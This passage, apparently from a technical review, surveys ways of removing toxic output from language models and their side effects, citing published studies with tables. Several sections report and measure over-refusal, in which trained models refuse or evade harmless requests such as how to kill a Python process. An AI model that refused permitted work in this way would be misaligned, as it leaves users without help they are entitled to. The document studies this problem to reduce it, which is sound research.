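Some harmful replies contain no clearly harmful word, such as the chatbot's reply that it wished to be invisible so that it could spy on people. Penalising "spy" would make the model worse at discussing espionage and would not stop it from saying "watch people in secret". The unlikelihood version of SLUNG, which penalised the toxic parts of Reddit posts, also seemed to make its model less likely to produce harmless Reddit writing.

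### Targeted Negative Training

In 2024, a group at New York University and Google tried to confine the damage by specifying the entire result they wanted. Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024), in *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training*, define the ideal repair as the original model with the probability of every bad output set to zero and all the others scaled up in proportion. Banning the tokens at the output has the same effect. Their method trains this result into the weights, so that the finished model needs no filter:

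1. The original model writes replies to a set of inputs.
2. A classifier or a person marks the bad tokens.
3. A program computes a target for each position. At a marked token, the target is the original model's probabilities with the bad token at zero and the rest rescaled. Everywhere else, it is the original model's probabilities unchanged.
4. Training adjusts a copy of the model to match the targets. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

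The loss covers the whole vocabulary at every position. If the model starts writing odd punctuation or repeating itself, its probabilities move away from the target and the loss rises. With unlikelihood training or gradient ascent, by contrast, the penalty at a marked position depends only on the probability of the bad token.

The researchers tested several versions on T5, a model with 220 million parameters, which they had trained to reply to online comments. About 8% of its replies contained toxic words. The table compares settings that cut this share by at least three quarters. Both older methods also applied an ordinary loss to the unmarked tokens. The last two columns count obvious faults in the replies to the test comments.

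| Training | Toxic replies | Replies identical to the original's | Repeated words | Stray question marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2% | 100% | 16 | 4 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.8% | 2% | 287 | 136 |
| Unlikelihood | 1.7% | 20% | 23 | 1,122 |
| Targeted Negative Training | 1.0% | 40% | 21 | 3 |

Gradient ascent changed nearly every reply, although more than 90% had contained nothing toxic. Unlikelihood training changed fewer, but it put stray pairs of question marks into about one reply in twenty. The question marks are an example of how lowering the probability of some words can raise the probability of others that nobody chose. Targeted Negative Training removed more toxicity than either method and added almost no faults of these kinds.

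Without the ordinary loss on the unmarked tokens, the older methods made the model's text completely disfluent within a few steps. He and Glass had also found that negative updates alone did not preserve a chatbot's abilities. A developer who has only a file of bad replies therefore also needs some good text, which can be just the harmless part of the model's own output.

The advantage was smaller on a second task, in which T5 summarised news articles and the bad tokens were invented details. At a 75% reduction, the comparison includes only one version of Targeted Negative Training, which left 99 repeated words and 67 stray question marks, compared with 127 and 324 for unlikelihood training. With a larger, one-billion-parameter model, Targeted Negative Training preserved the original summaries better for reductions of up to 50%, but had difficulty achieving larger ones. The older methods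 could remove more, but produced many more visible faults.

The toxicity result also depends on a weak classifier, which both marked the bad tokens and measured the improvement. The classifier scored about 66 out of 100 on a measure that accounts for both missed words and false alarms. The tests covered only each model's most likely reply, which reveals little about rare failures.

The method also doesn't solve the problem of substitutes. In the three-word example, its target still gives "fool" a probability of 75%, and Zhang and colleagues warn that similar bad words may become more common if nobody has marked them. They suggest repeating the procedure as new ones turn up. Removing "idiot" and then "fool" gives the same target as removing them together, so the order doesn't matter. Each round needs the original model in memory alongside the copy, so training takes more resources, but using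 the finished model does not.

### Searching for failures that have become rare

Training on sampled replies becomes less useful as a repair succeeds. If a model gives one harmful reply in 100,000, a batch of a few hundred will usually contain none, so the developer has no harmful replies to make less likely.

Zhao and colleagues dealt with this by training a second model to imitate the first one's worst behaviour. It learns to produce replies that the first model could plausibly have written but that score badly on a reward model, a program that rates the quality of replies. The researchers weight these samples to correct for the second model's biases, then apply gradient ascent to make them less likely in the first model. Meanwhile, ordinary reinforcement learning keeps the first model's average reward high. As the first model improves, the second learns to produce whatever failures remain.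 The "probabilistic inference" in the paper's title refers to drawing these samples, which come from a distribution that is too hard to sample directly.

In a small demonstration, they trained the 2019-era model DistilGPT2 to add two tokens to "This man is a". Because the output was so short, they could calculate the exact probability of a swear word instead of estimating it from samples. Standard reinforcement learning reduced that probability quickly at first, then barely lowered it further. The new method continued to reduce it and reached a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward.

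But by then, the repaired model's typical completions were "member member" and "contributor contributor". A toxicity score could not reveal this failure because neither phrase is toxic. Zhao and colleagues attribute the repetition to a quirk of the toxicity classifier and the lack of a penalty for losing fluency. The repetition is not clear evidence against gradient ascent, since these phrases earned a high reward. When the researchers added a penalty for drifting from the original model, the completions included "good man", "world leader" and "college professor".

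They kept such a penalty in their larger experiments, which trained chatbots with 135 million and one billion parameters on 20,000 prompts, some ordinary and some meant to provoke harmful replies. The new method gave a better trade-off between average quality and very bad replies than standard reinforcement learning. The advantage was clear for the larger model, and for the smaller one at low rates of bad replies. The new method also made half as many updates to the chatbot, because the second model used the rest of the sampling budget. The weight of the gradient ascent still needed tuning, since too high a weight lowered average quality and too low a weight left more bad replies.

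The same reward model guided the training and determined which replies counted as very bad, so an independent judge might have found a smaller improvement. The examples are still encouraging. When asked for insults to use on a disabled veteran, the larger chatbot declined and suggested respectful alternatives, and it still explained how to use a plunger. The method also produces a second model that has learned to write the worst replies it can, which a developer would have to keep from leaking.

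### Lost capability

Besides producing stray punctuation, a damaged model may know less or reason worse, which is harder to see. In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) applied gradient ascent to harmful replies in two chatbots, Gemma 2 with two billion parameters and Llama 3 with eight billion. Accuracy dropped substantially on the HellaSwag and MMLU tests. The researchers concluded that developers should not use plain gradient ascent for safety training.

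A modified version, negative preference optimization (NPO), fades out as it succeeds. Let r be the probability of the harmful reply in the model being trained, divided by its probability in the starting model. The loss is

(2/β) × ln(1 + r^β)

where β controls how quickly the push fades. Compared with plain gradient ascent, the push has a relative strength of 2r^β/(1 + r^β). At the start r is 1 and the strength is also 1. With β at 0.5, the value that the researchers used, the strength has fallen to 0.18 by the time the reply is a hundredth as likely as it was.

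The penalty in unlikelihood training also weakens, but its strength depends on the token's current probability, so a word that was always common is still penalized strongly. NPO measures how much the probability of the whole reply has changed since training began, which limits how far one bad example can move the model. Like unlikelihood training, NPO provides no information about what should replace the reply.

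### Preference training supplies a better answer

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of better and worse replies to the same input. If r₊ and r₋ are the probabilities of the better and worse replies, each divided by its value in the starting model, the loss is

ln(1 + (r₋/r₊)^β)

The loss falls when the better reply becomes more likely relative to the worse one. In the three-word example, the developer could pair "friend" as the better reply with "idiot" as the worse. With β at 1, the first step of size 1 raises the logit of "friend" by 0.5, lowers that of "idiot" by 0.5 and leaves "fool" alone. The probabilities become 44% for "idiot", 36% for "fool" and 20% for "friend". When further steps have reduced "idiot" to 7%, "friend" is at 66% and "fool" is at 27%. The developer never marked "fool" as bad, but it loses probability because "friend" gains so much. Under unlikelihood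 training alone, "fool" took nearly all the probability that "idiot" lost.

This advantage is less secure with full replies, because the loss depends only on the ratio between the two replies' probabilities. Suppose training makes the better reply half as likely as before and the worse reply a hundredth as likely. With β at 0.5, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13, even though both replies have lost probability and other replies have gained it. Zhao, Cai and colleagues found signs of this when they measured the probability of a refusal after the beginning of a harmful reply. DPO had made the refusal less likely than in the original model. The training signal also weakens once the better reply has gained a large lead over the worse one, even if its own probability is still low.

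Their alternative, dual-objective optimization for refusal (DOOR), uses ordinary training to raise the probability of the better reply, by an amount that doesn't depend on the harmful reply, and NPO to lower the probability of the harmful one. A weighted version gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for a refusal, such as "cannot". All the methods in the table also used 400 harmless training examples to preserve general abilities.

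| Training | Llama 3: HellaSwag accuracy | Llama 3: XSTest refusals | Gemma 2: HellaSwag accuracy | Gemma 2: XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.7% | 40.9% | 53.6% | 42.2% |
| Ordinary training on refusals | 56.4% | 39.6% | 51.3% | 40.0% |
| DPO | 56.4% | 45.6% | 47.8% | 43.8% |
| DOOR | 56.5% | 40.7% | 50.4% | 40.7% |
| Weighted DOOR | 57.3% | 44.0% | 50.7% | 44.0% |

DPO lowered the small Gemma model's accuracy by nearly six percentage points, about twice as much as the other methods did. The losses on Llama were slight. The refusal rates are useful only for comparing the rows. The researchers describe them as refusals of 350 safe questions, but XSTest has only 250 safe ones, so the set probably included some unsafe questions that a model should refuse.

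Supplying a better reply therefore reduces the risk that the model shifts probability to another insult, but it doesn't guarantee fluent writing. In the *Antislop* experiments, DPO lowered the quality of stories, while FTPO largely preserved it. FTPO stops adjusting probabilities once the better tokens have a sufficient lead.

The developer also has to choose the better replies carefully. The experiments with DOOR used requests for dangerous or abusive material, so a refusal was always suitable. But most of the questions that drew offensive replies from DeepMind's chatbot were harmless small talk. If the developer paired each of those replies with "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", the model would learn to refuse when someone asks which superpower it would like. That question needs an actual answer, such as a wish to fly, and someone has to write it or check one written by a model.

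## Refusals of harmless requests and loss of harmless speech

Suppose a user asks a chatbot "How to kill a Python process", meaning how to stop a running program written in the Python language. A repair meant to prevent violent replies can spoil the answer in three ways:

1. The chatbot refuses, saying that it can't help anyone to kill.
2. It evades the question. It warns that stopping a program can lose data and suggests asking an administrator, but never gives the command.
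3. It tries to help and gives a wrong command, because the repair has made the model worse at the subject or at the user's dialect.

The usual method of searching replies for stock phrases finds refusals but misses evasion and lost ability. A person or a judge model can find evasion by checking whether the reply contains an answer. Tests in the affected subject or dialect can detect lost ability.

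### How refusals spread

In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) use the Python question as their example of over-refusal. They trained three small models on 20,000 ordinary requests with helpful answers and 1,000 harmful requests with refusals. After training, the two larger models gave safe replies to more than 90% of the harmful requests in five test sets. But all three models refused between 21% and 34% of the safe questions in XSTest.

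The researchers explain this with gradients, much as influence estimates trace an output to its training data. Training a model to refuse one request changes its weights, which raises its chance of refusing a second request roughly in proportion to how well the two requests' gradients match.

Suppose a model had only two weights. Adding 1 to the first weight raises its refusal score for "How do I kill a person?" by 3, and adding 1 to the second raises it by 1. The corresponding changes are 2 and −1 for the Python question, and 1 and −3 for a question about hurricanes. Training the model to refuse the first question moves the weights in the direction (3, 1). A step of (3, 1) raises the refusal score for that question by 3×3 + 1×1 = 10 and for the Python question by 3×2 − 1×1 = 5. The score for the hurricane question is unchanged, because 3×1 − 1×3 = 0.

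In the real models, harmful requests and their harmless lookalikes had very similar gradients, and ordinary refusal training hardly changed this. In the smallest model, the probability of refusing even a normal request reached about 10% in the early and middle stages of training. The similarity measurements are approximate and cover only 25 requests of each kind. They also cover only the first token of the reply, though that token largely determines whether the model refuses.

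### Harmless wording as a cue

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, looked for the wording that leads models trained to refuse harmful requests to refuse harmless ones too. One harmful training request asks for help creating a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as genuine users. Most of its wording is harmless, including "Can you help me" and "create a video". Because the model is trained to refuse the whole request, it can learn to refuse harmless requests that contain similar wording. Xue and colleagues call these harmless parts refusal triggers.

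To collect triggers, they had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training request without the harm and checked that GPT-4o would answer the new version. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about retrieving documents "legally and securely". They then trained a version of Llama 3 that had lost its original safety training, giving refusals a weight of 20% and ordinary answers 80%. After this training, the model refused 71% of the triggers, up from 4%, but only 45% of loose paraphrases that dropped many of the details.

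The researchers also studied a Llama 2 model trained on refusals. They measured how closely the numbers that its later layers computed at the last token of each request matched the numbers for the triggers. Harmless requests that the model refused were closer to their nearest triggers than requests that it answered. This is a correlation, so something else about those requests could have caused the refusals. The paraphrasing experiment makes the explanation more convincing because the researchers changed the wording themselves and refusals fell.

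If triggers cause over-refusal, training the model to answer them should reduce it. The next table compares training on about 22,000 ordinary examples from the Alpaca dataset with training on 248 answered triggers. Both sets include the same refusals.

| Test | Before training | Refusals and Alpaca | Refusals and answered triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user requests refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
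| School mathematics problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| OR-Bench hard set refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| SORRY-Bench harmful requests answered | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The answered triggers prevented most of the damage with only a small loss of safety. Xue and colleagues write that refusals fell below the baseline, but in their figures this is true only in comparison with Alpaca, and the model still refused more than it had before training. A model that refuses nearly all school mathematics is also an extreme case, since Lu and colleagues mixed refusals with Alpaca too and their models refused far less.

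### The apology and the reasons

A typical refusal has a stock statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and then some reasons. *Refuse without Refusal* tests which part causes needless refusals. The researchers trained base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests, and changed only the form of the replies to the harmful ones. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

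| Reply to harmful requests in training | Safe XSTest questions answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Statement, then reasons | 39% | 2% |
| Statement alone | 48% | 2% |
| Reasons, then statement | 60% | 4% |
| Reasons alone | 71% | 6% |
| Reasons alone, naming the requested action | 80% | 5% |

The harmful requests in the last column come from the MaliciousInstruct test set. On a second set, AdvBench, the model answered 2% of requests with or without the statement. Removing the apology therefore helped a great deal and reduced safety only slightly. The judge counted partial refusals and overcautious replies as unanswered, so the middle column includes evasive replies as well as refusals.

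The researchers suggest that a fixed opening statement encourages the model to connect the statement with risky-looking words and ignore the rest of the request. To test this, they added the statement only to replies to requests containing one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions about shooting, such as those about photography, compared with 88% when no reply had the statement. The share of questions it answered containing "drug", "kill" or "steal" hardly changed. It answered fewer questions about money whichever word the researchers chose, so the effect isn't entirely limited to the chosen word.

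Much of the damage seems to come from repeating the same opening, whatever its words mean. When every set of reasons began with "Thank you for asking!" instead of an apology, the model answered only 44% of the safe XSTest questions. With 15 differently worded refusal statements in place of one, it answered 55%.

The same thing happened without training when the researchers put two example replies to harmful requests into the prompt of the original Llama model. The model answered 52% of the safe XSTest questions when the examples had a statement and reasons, and 81% when they had reasons alone. A conditioning prompt can therefore reduce a chatbot's needless refusals by showing it how to explain a danger without an apology.

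### Which repairs teach refusal

A conditioning prompt causes over-refusal more directly than the other three repairs, because cautious instructions make a model more likely to refuse and example refusals give it a pattern to copy.

A blocklist doesn't change what the model has learned, so it can't teach refusal. But a canned reply still looks to the user like a refusal, and rewording around a blocked term can look evasive. Removing training data doesn't teach refusal either, although it can leave gaps in the model's knowledge. If the developer then adds refusal training to cover the removed subject, the refusals may spread, as they did in the document-filtered medical model.

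Unlikelihood training can make a model with safety training refuse more often, even though it doesn't itself teach refusal. When training lowers the probability of a bad token, the most likely alternative gains the most probability, and in such a model that alternative may begin a refusal. Suppose the model begins its reply to a cheeky question with "Well" 60% of the time, "Sorry" 30% and "Ha" 10%. If the developer penalises "Well" because it often leads to an insult, "Sorry" will gain more than "Ha". This was less likely to happen with Dialogue-Prompted Gopher, which had no refusal training.

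### What a word list removed from C4

A repair can also make a model worse at a dialect or topic without causing any refusals. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) studied how the C4 web corpus was filtered. Its creators had discarded every page containing any word on a public list of "dirty, naughty, obscene" words, which was originally used to keep a search engine's suggestions clean. This removed about 30 million of 395 million pages, or 8% of the pages but 21% of the tokens, probably because a long page is more likely to contain a listed word.

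Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 groups by subject. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were mostly sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. The blocklist was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation. The researchers read a small sample of these and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither sexual nor offensive. Most of the pages they read were sexual or offensive, but the list also removed discussions of same-sex marriage.

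A program estimated each page's dialect from its word choice. The list removed 42% of the pages the program classed as African American English and 32% of those it classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those it classed as white-aligned English. African American English, which has its own consistent grammar and over 30 million speakers, made up 0.07% of C4 after the filtering.

Later work casts some doubt on the 42% figure. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) had three native speakers of African American English read C4 pages that the same program had classed as being in that dialect. Even among pages classed with at least 90% confidence, they found features of the dialect in only 23%. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The blocklist did reduce the frequency of every grammatical feature of the dialect that the researchers measured,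 so the bias seems real, but its size is uncertain.

### Detoxified models and African American English

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, measured the effect on a model's own output. They applied four repairs to GPT-2:

- further training on non-toxic comments
- PPLM, which uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal numbers as it writes
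- GeDi, which uses a second, smaller language model to steer the choice of each token
- writing ten continuations and keeping the least toxic

Perplexity here measures how poorly the repaired model itself predicts tweets by real people. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

Before any repair, perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on the same messages in white-aligned English. As the researchers strengthened GeDi, the ratio rose to almost 400. That figure exaggerates the practical damage, because a few words with near-zero probability can dominate perplexity. Human ratings are easier to interpret, and crowdworkers compared the repaired models' continuations of 100 half-tweets, 50 in each dialect, with the original model's. The repaired models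 did worse when the half-tweet was in African American English, most clearly at staying on topic.

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments that all four methods depended on. Labellers who don't know a dialect often mistake it for rudeness. Many toxic comments also attack minorities, so a classifier can learn to treat a minority group's name as a sign of toxicity. Any repair guided by such a classifier, including unlikelihood training, can inherit both mistakes, and strengthening the repair makes them worse.

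### Whether the harm persists

Recent filters show similar biases. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity or quality, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English than white-aligned English. African American English made up between 0.0009% and 0.18% of the pages in the training corpora they examined, with the lowest share in a corpus restricted to educational text.

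The word list from C4 also affects women more than men. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) found that it removed 4.2% of sentences naming Western women and 2.3% of those naming Western men. Two quality filters instead removed a larger share of the text about men, and they removed far more text overall, up to 45% for some groups. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a study of queer slang, likewise suggests that quality filters may matter more than toxicity filters. A small model was worse at predicting slang terms that a quality filter scored low, while toxicity scores made no clear difference. Developers who replace a crude toxicity filter may therefore still lose much harmless text.

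Programs that check a chatbot's messages can repeat the bias. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on web sentences. Meta's Llama Guard flagged 38.1% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 21.5% of those mentioning cisgender people, and the other two showed similar gaps. These rates are high because every sentence had already set off at least one training-data filter. Two students who read a sample would have kept 91.3% of what the three programs flagged, but the researchers deliberately included many disputed cases in the sample.

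The evidence on the chatbots themselves is less consistent. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts about people's identities in English and none in Swahili, while Gemini refused none in either language. GPT-5.2 refused 17.8% of the English prompts about a "Black person". Haq and Saldías (*Dialect vs Demographics*, 2026) found that two open models refused more often when users said they were Black, but almost never when the prompts were written in imitated African American English. The models' replies to these dialect prompts were also more negative about sensitive subjects. The researchers wrote the dialect prompts with help from a language model, so real speakers might get different results.

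A model that refuses less often may still handle African American English badly. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models on real tweets, and all six tended to continue the dialect in standard English. A writing assistant that did this would replace the user's voice without refusing any request.

None of these newer studies tests a current model before and after a repair, as Xu and colleagues did with GPT-2. They show that biased filters and weak handling of dialects are still common, but models could also handle dialects poorly because their training data contained little dialect text to begin with.

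### How much over-refusal to accept

People disagree about how much over-refusal is acceptable partly because they differ in how they weigh refusing harmless requests against answering harmful ones. Xue and colleagues rank models by adding the average refusal rate on harmless tests to the average rate of harmful answers, which gives the two rates equal weight. By this measure, the Llama model trained with answered triggers is much better than the one trained with Alpaca. The first refused 28.5% of harmless requests and answered 4.4% of harmful ones, while the second refused 89.6% and answered 0.5%.

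Someone who cares mainly about misuse could still prefer the Alpaca model. Suppose that 1% of requests were harmful and these rates held for all requests. Out of 10,000 requests, the Alpaca model would give about four fewer harmful answers but refuse about 6,000 more harmless requests. It would be the better choice only if a harmful answer did at least 1,500 times as much damage as a needless refusal. An insult in small talk clearly doesn't, but instructions for making a biological weapon might, so it makes little sense to set one acceptable rate of over-refusal for every subject.

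The average refusal rate also doesn't show who is refused. If needless refusals mostly affect people who mention being gay or Muslim, a rate of 2% may be worse than a rate of 4% spread evenly. Refusals of harmful requests can be uneven too. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models refused requests for harmful text about men less often than requests for harmful text about transgender people. A test that uses only harmless requests would miss this unequal protection.

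Lu and colleagues argue that developers can avoid much of this trade-off by first improving the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Before the refusal training, they add a stage that pushes the model's internal representations of the two kinds of request apart, using 500 harmful requests and the 250 safe questions from XSTest. The table gives results without and with this stage on OR-Bench rather than XSTest, because XSTest was part of the training.

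| Model | OR-Bench requests answered | Safe replies to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 72% → 83% | 72% → 81% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 34% → 71% | 95% → 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59% → 85% | 93% → 91% |

Both errors fell in the smallest model. In the larger two, needless refusals fell sharply, but safety dropped by one or two percentage points. Adding the XSTest questions, with helpful answers, to the refusal training worked less well. However, the extra stage lowered Llama's score on a set of science questions from 45% to 39%.

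Distinguishing harmful from harmless text more accurately can't remove the trade-off completely. A virologist and a terrorist may type the same question, and no model can tell them apart by the wording. The model also learns what counts as harmful from human labels. If the labellers mistake a dialect for abuse, a model that follows their labels more accurately will treat the dialect's speakers worse.

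## Experiments that compare the repairs directly

Most of the studies described so far tested one kind of repair, each with its own model, prompts and classifier, so nobody can rank the repairs by comparing their figures. Three studies, from 2020, 2021 and 2023, each tested several repairs on the same model. The models had between 124 million and 1.4 billion parameters and no safety training, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

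### A word filter, labels and clean text on GPT-2

*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) introduced a test that many later toxicity studies reused. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. GPT-2 generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and Perspective API scored their toxicity.

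They then tried several repairs, including these three:

- Clean text: they trained GPT-2 further on about 150,000 documents from the least toxic 2% of a web corpus.
- Control tokens: they trained it further on a random sample from the same corpus, with a "toxic" or "nontoxic" label before each document, and put the "nontoxic" label before every test prompt.
- Word filter: they set the probability of completing any word on a list of profanities and slurs to zero. The creators of C4 had used the same list to discard web pages.

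The table shows how often at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic.

| Repair | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 88% | 18.04 |
| Clean text | 23% | 59% | 18.57 |
| Control tokens | 44% | 84% | 18.91 |
| Word filter | 43% | 81% | – |

Further training on clean text worked far better than the other two repairs and hardly affected perplexity. The word filter achieved little, which would make sense if most toxic sentences can be written without the listed words. The filter has no perplexity figure. Its perplexity would be infinite on any test text containing a listed word, because it gives that word a probability of zero.

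The weak result for control tokens may have more to do with the training data than with the method. Only about 2% of the documents in the corpus were toxic, so a random sample of 150,000 would include roughly 3,000 with the "toxic" label, which is few for learning the contrast. Each label also applied to a whole document, so insults on a page that was mild on average did not get the "toxic" label. The model with clean text had trained only on the cleanest pages. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the method with the effect of better data.

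PPLM, which uses a classifier to adjust the model's internal numbers, did best, at 17% for harmless prompts. But it took 14 seconds per continuation instead of 0.2, so the researchers drew only 10 continuations per prompt. Drawing fewer continuations could by itself have lowered plain GPT-2's rate from 48% to as little as 23%.

No repair was reliable. For 327 of the prompts, every model in the study, repaired or not, wrote at least one continuation that scored 0.9 or more. Some of these prompts were harmless fragments ending in an opening quotation mark or words such as "full of".

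Perspective API was also less accurate on GPT-2's writing than on human writing. Three of the researchers rated 100 web documents and 100 GPT-2 texts themselves. The correlation between their ratings and the automatic scores was 0.83 for the web documents and 0.65 for the GPT-2 texts.

### Filtering the data or filtering the output

A model given further training on clean text has already learned from toxic text. A year later, Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind tested a more thorough method, filtering the data before training, in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on C4, after removing every document with a Perspective API score above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. These thresholds left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents.

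They compared this with an output filter. The model wrote up to four continuations, and the software returned the first one that a separate classifier scored below 0.01. If none did, it returned the one with the lowest score. The toxicity percentages are again the share of prompts with at least one toxic result in 25. LAMBADA tests how well a model predicts the last word of a passage.

| Model | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts | LAMBADA accuracy |
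|---|---|---|---|
| All of C4 | 44% | 87% | 50.1% |
| 85% of C4 | 28% | 63% | 48.5% |
| 57% of C4 | 20% | 56% | 43.9% |
| 22% of C4 | 17% | 41% | 34.9% |
| All of C4, with output filter | 5% | 31% | – |
| 22% of C4, with output filter | 1% | 8% | – |

The output filter alone did better than even the strictest data filter, and it didn't change the model's weights. However, the model may have to generate up to four times as much text. Combining the two filters worked better than using either one alone.

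Only 0.6% of C4's documents had a toxicity score of 0.5 or more, so even the loosest data filter deleted about 25 times as many documents as were probably toxic. The model trained with the strictest filter did worse on LAMBADA than an unfiltered model less than a third of its size, with 417 million parameters. Much of the damage was to its ability to predict toxic text. Its loss rose by 34% on the most toxic test documents and by 7% on the least toxic ones.

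Human raters judged the short continuations about as grammatical, comprehensible and relevant as before, so a developer who checked only the quality of short samples would have missed the loss of ability.

### Human readers and the remaining alarms

Toxicity was at 1% for harmless prompts, so Welbl and colleagues doubted that further improvements in the score meant anything. They had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations from every version of the model. The raters agreed that the repairs had reduced toxicity, and the versions with lower automatic scores generally had lower human scores too.

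However, among continuations that still had an automatic toxicity score above 0.75, people found far fewer toxic ones than the scores implied, and the gap widened as the repairs got stronger. After the strongest repairs, people judged most of these texts non-toxic. This is less certain for the combination of all three methods (both filters and PPLM), because only three of its texts scored above 0.75.

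Many of the doubtful cases mentioned minorities. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the flagged continuations from the unfiltered model and in 30.2% of those from the model with the strictest data filter. One researcher read 50 flagged texts and judged about a third false alarms, a third toxic and a third unclear. A developer who kept tightening the filter to remove the remaining alarms would therefore remove a good deal of harmless text about gay people.

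The data filters had already made the model worse at predicting such text. Before filtering, its loss was 3.414 on Wikipedia sentences about actresses and 3.412 on those about male actors. Afterwards, it rose more for the actresses. Of the four ethnic groups tested, Hispanic Americans had been the easiest for the model to predict text about, and loss rose the most for them. Loss also rose more on tweets in African American English than on tweets in white-aligned English, although the model had already been worse at African American English before filtering.

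Automatic scores were misleading about how the strictly filtered model replied to different dialects. With tweets as prompts, they gave a toxicity probability of 22% for replies to African American English and 14% for the other replies. Human raters judged 2% of the replies to African American English and 4% of the others to be toxic, a difference well within the margin of error.

Output filtering seemed fairer, since it raised the loss by a similar 0.09 to 0.13 for every group. But loss is a poor detector of this kind of bias, as the researchers prove. If a filter lets through at least a share ε of the model's drafts, it can raise the loss per token on a text of n tokens by at most

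−ln(ε) / n

If a biased filter discarded 99 of every 100 texts about actresses, the loss would rise by at most 0.046 with ε at 0.01 and texts of 100 tokens, and nobody would notice. A large difference in loss is therefore good evidence of bias, but a small one doesn't rule it out. Counting how often the filter rejects harmless drafts about each group would be a better check.

### Filtering, conditional training and unlikelihood

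The comparison closest to DeepMind's list of repairs came in 2023. Its authors included Ethan Perez, who had led the red-teaming study. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. They set three tasks: avoiding toxic text, avoiding personal information, and writing Python code that follows the language's style guide. An automatic scorer graded every sentence or line of code in the training data, and each method used the grades differently:

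- Filtering discarded documents with a poor average grade and repeated the rest until the model had seen the same number of tokens.
- Conditional training put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line.
- Unlikelihood training applied the ordinary loss to good sentences and penalised every token in the bad ones.

They also tried two methods that gave better sentences more weight in training. Both did poorly.

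The researchers had each model write 4,096 texts without a prompt and averaged the toxicity scores. The average was 0.0141 with ordinary training and 0.0011 with conditional training, about a thirteenth as much. The model with conditional training was also slightly more accurate than the ordinary one on LAMBADA. Gehman and colleagues had labelled documents, but these researchers labelled single sentences and found that this worked substantially better. They also used the labels from the start of training. Together, these changes probably explain why the method came out best here after barely working on GPT-2.

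Filtering came first or second for good behaviour on every task, and beat conditional training on code style. To estimate general ability, the researchers measured how far each model's probabilities were from those of GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger 2020 model, or from a related model for code. By this measure, filtering did more damage than any other method on personal information and on code. The scorer for personal information counted the names of people, places and organisations, so the filter probably deleted a lot of news and history. On code, however, filtering was the only method that matched ordinary training when the models had 100 attempts at each of a set of programming problems.

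Unlikelihood training had the most varied results. It reduced toxicity a great deal, but reduced personal information and style errors only slightly. On LAMBADA, the model trained on the toxicity task had very low accuracy, while the one trained on the personal information task did as well as an ordinary model.

The published settings explain only part of this. The penalty had a hundredth of the weight on code that it had in the other two tasks, which may be why it changed so little there. But the weight was the same for toxicity and personal information (an α of 1), so it can't explain why those two results differed. The toxicity task may have lost accuracy because its threshold was so low. The penalty applied to any sentence with a toxicity score above about 0.0008, which must have included many harmless ones. Wang and colleagues later penalised only the definitely toxic parts of Reddit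 posts and did much less damage.

The differences between the methods grew under automated red teaming, in which another model spent ten rounds looking for prompts that would draw bad output from each trained model. Unlikelihood training was by far the most resistant on toxicity and the least resistant on personal information. The most effective prompt found against each model drew replies with an average toxicity of 0.96 from the ordinary model, 0.16 from the model with conditional training, and 0.008 from the one with unlikelihood training.

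The model that produced that impressive last number had lost much of its ability to predict how a passage ends. It may fail to continue a hostile prompt in the natural way, which a toxicity score can't distinguish from good behaviour. Its unprompted texts were still about as varied as an ordinary model's and only slightly more repetitive. No method was safe against a persistent attacker, since the average score was still rising after ten rounds for all of them.

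A more general weakness is that the study used the same scorers to grade its training data and its results. The human check on Welbl and colleagues' models shows how much this can matter once scores are very low. The study also left out at least one possible alternative to conditional training. Li and colleagues suggest that adding toxic text without labels is simpler and gives a better balance between toxicity and fluency.

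### Deleting text or penalising it

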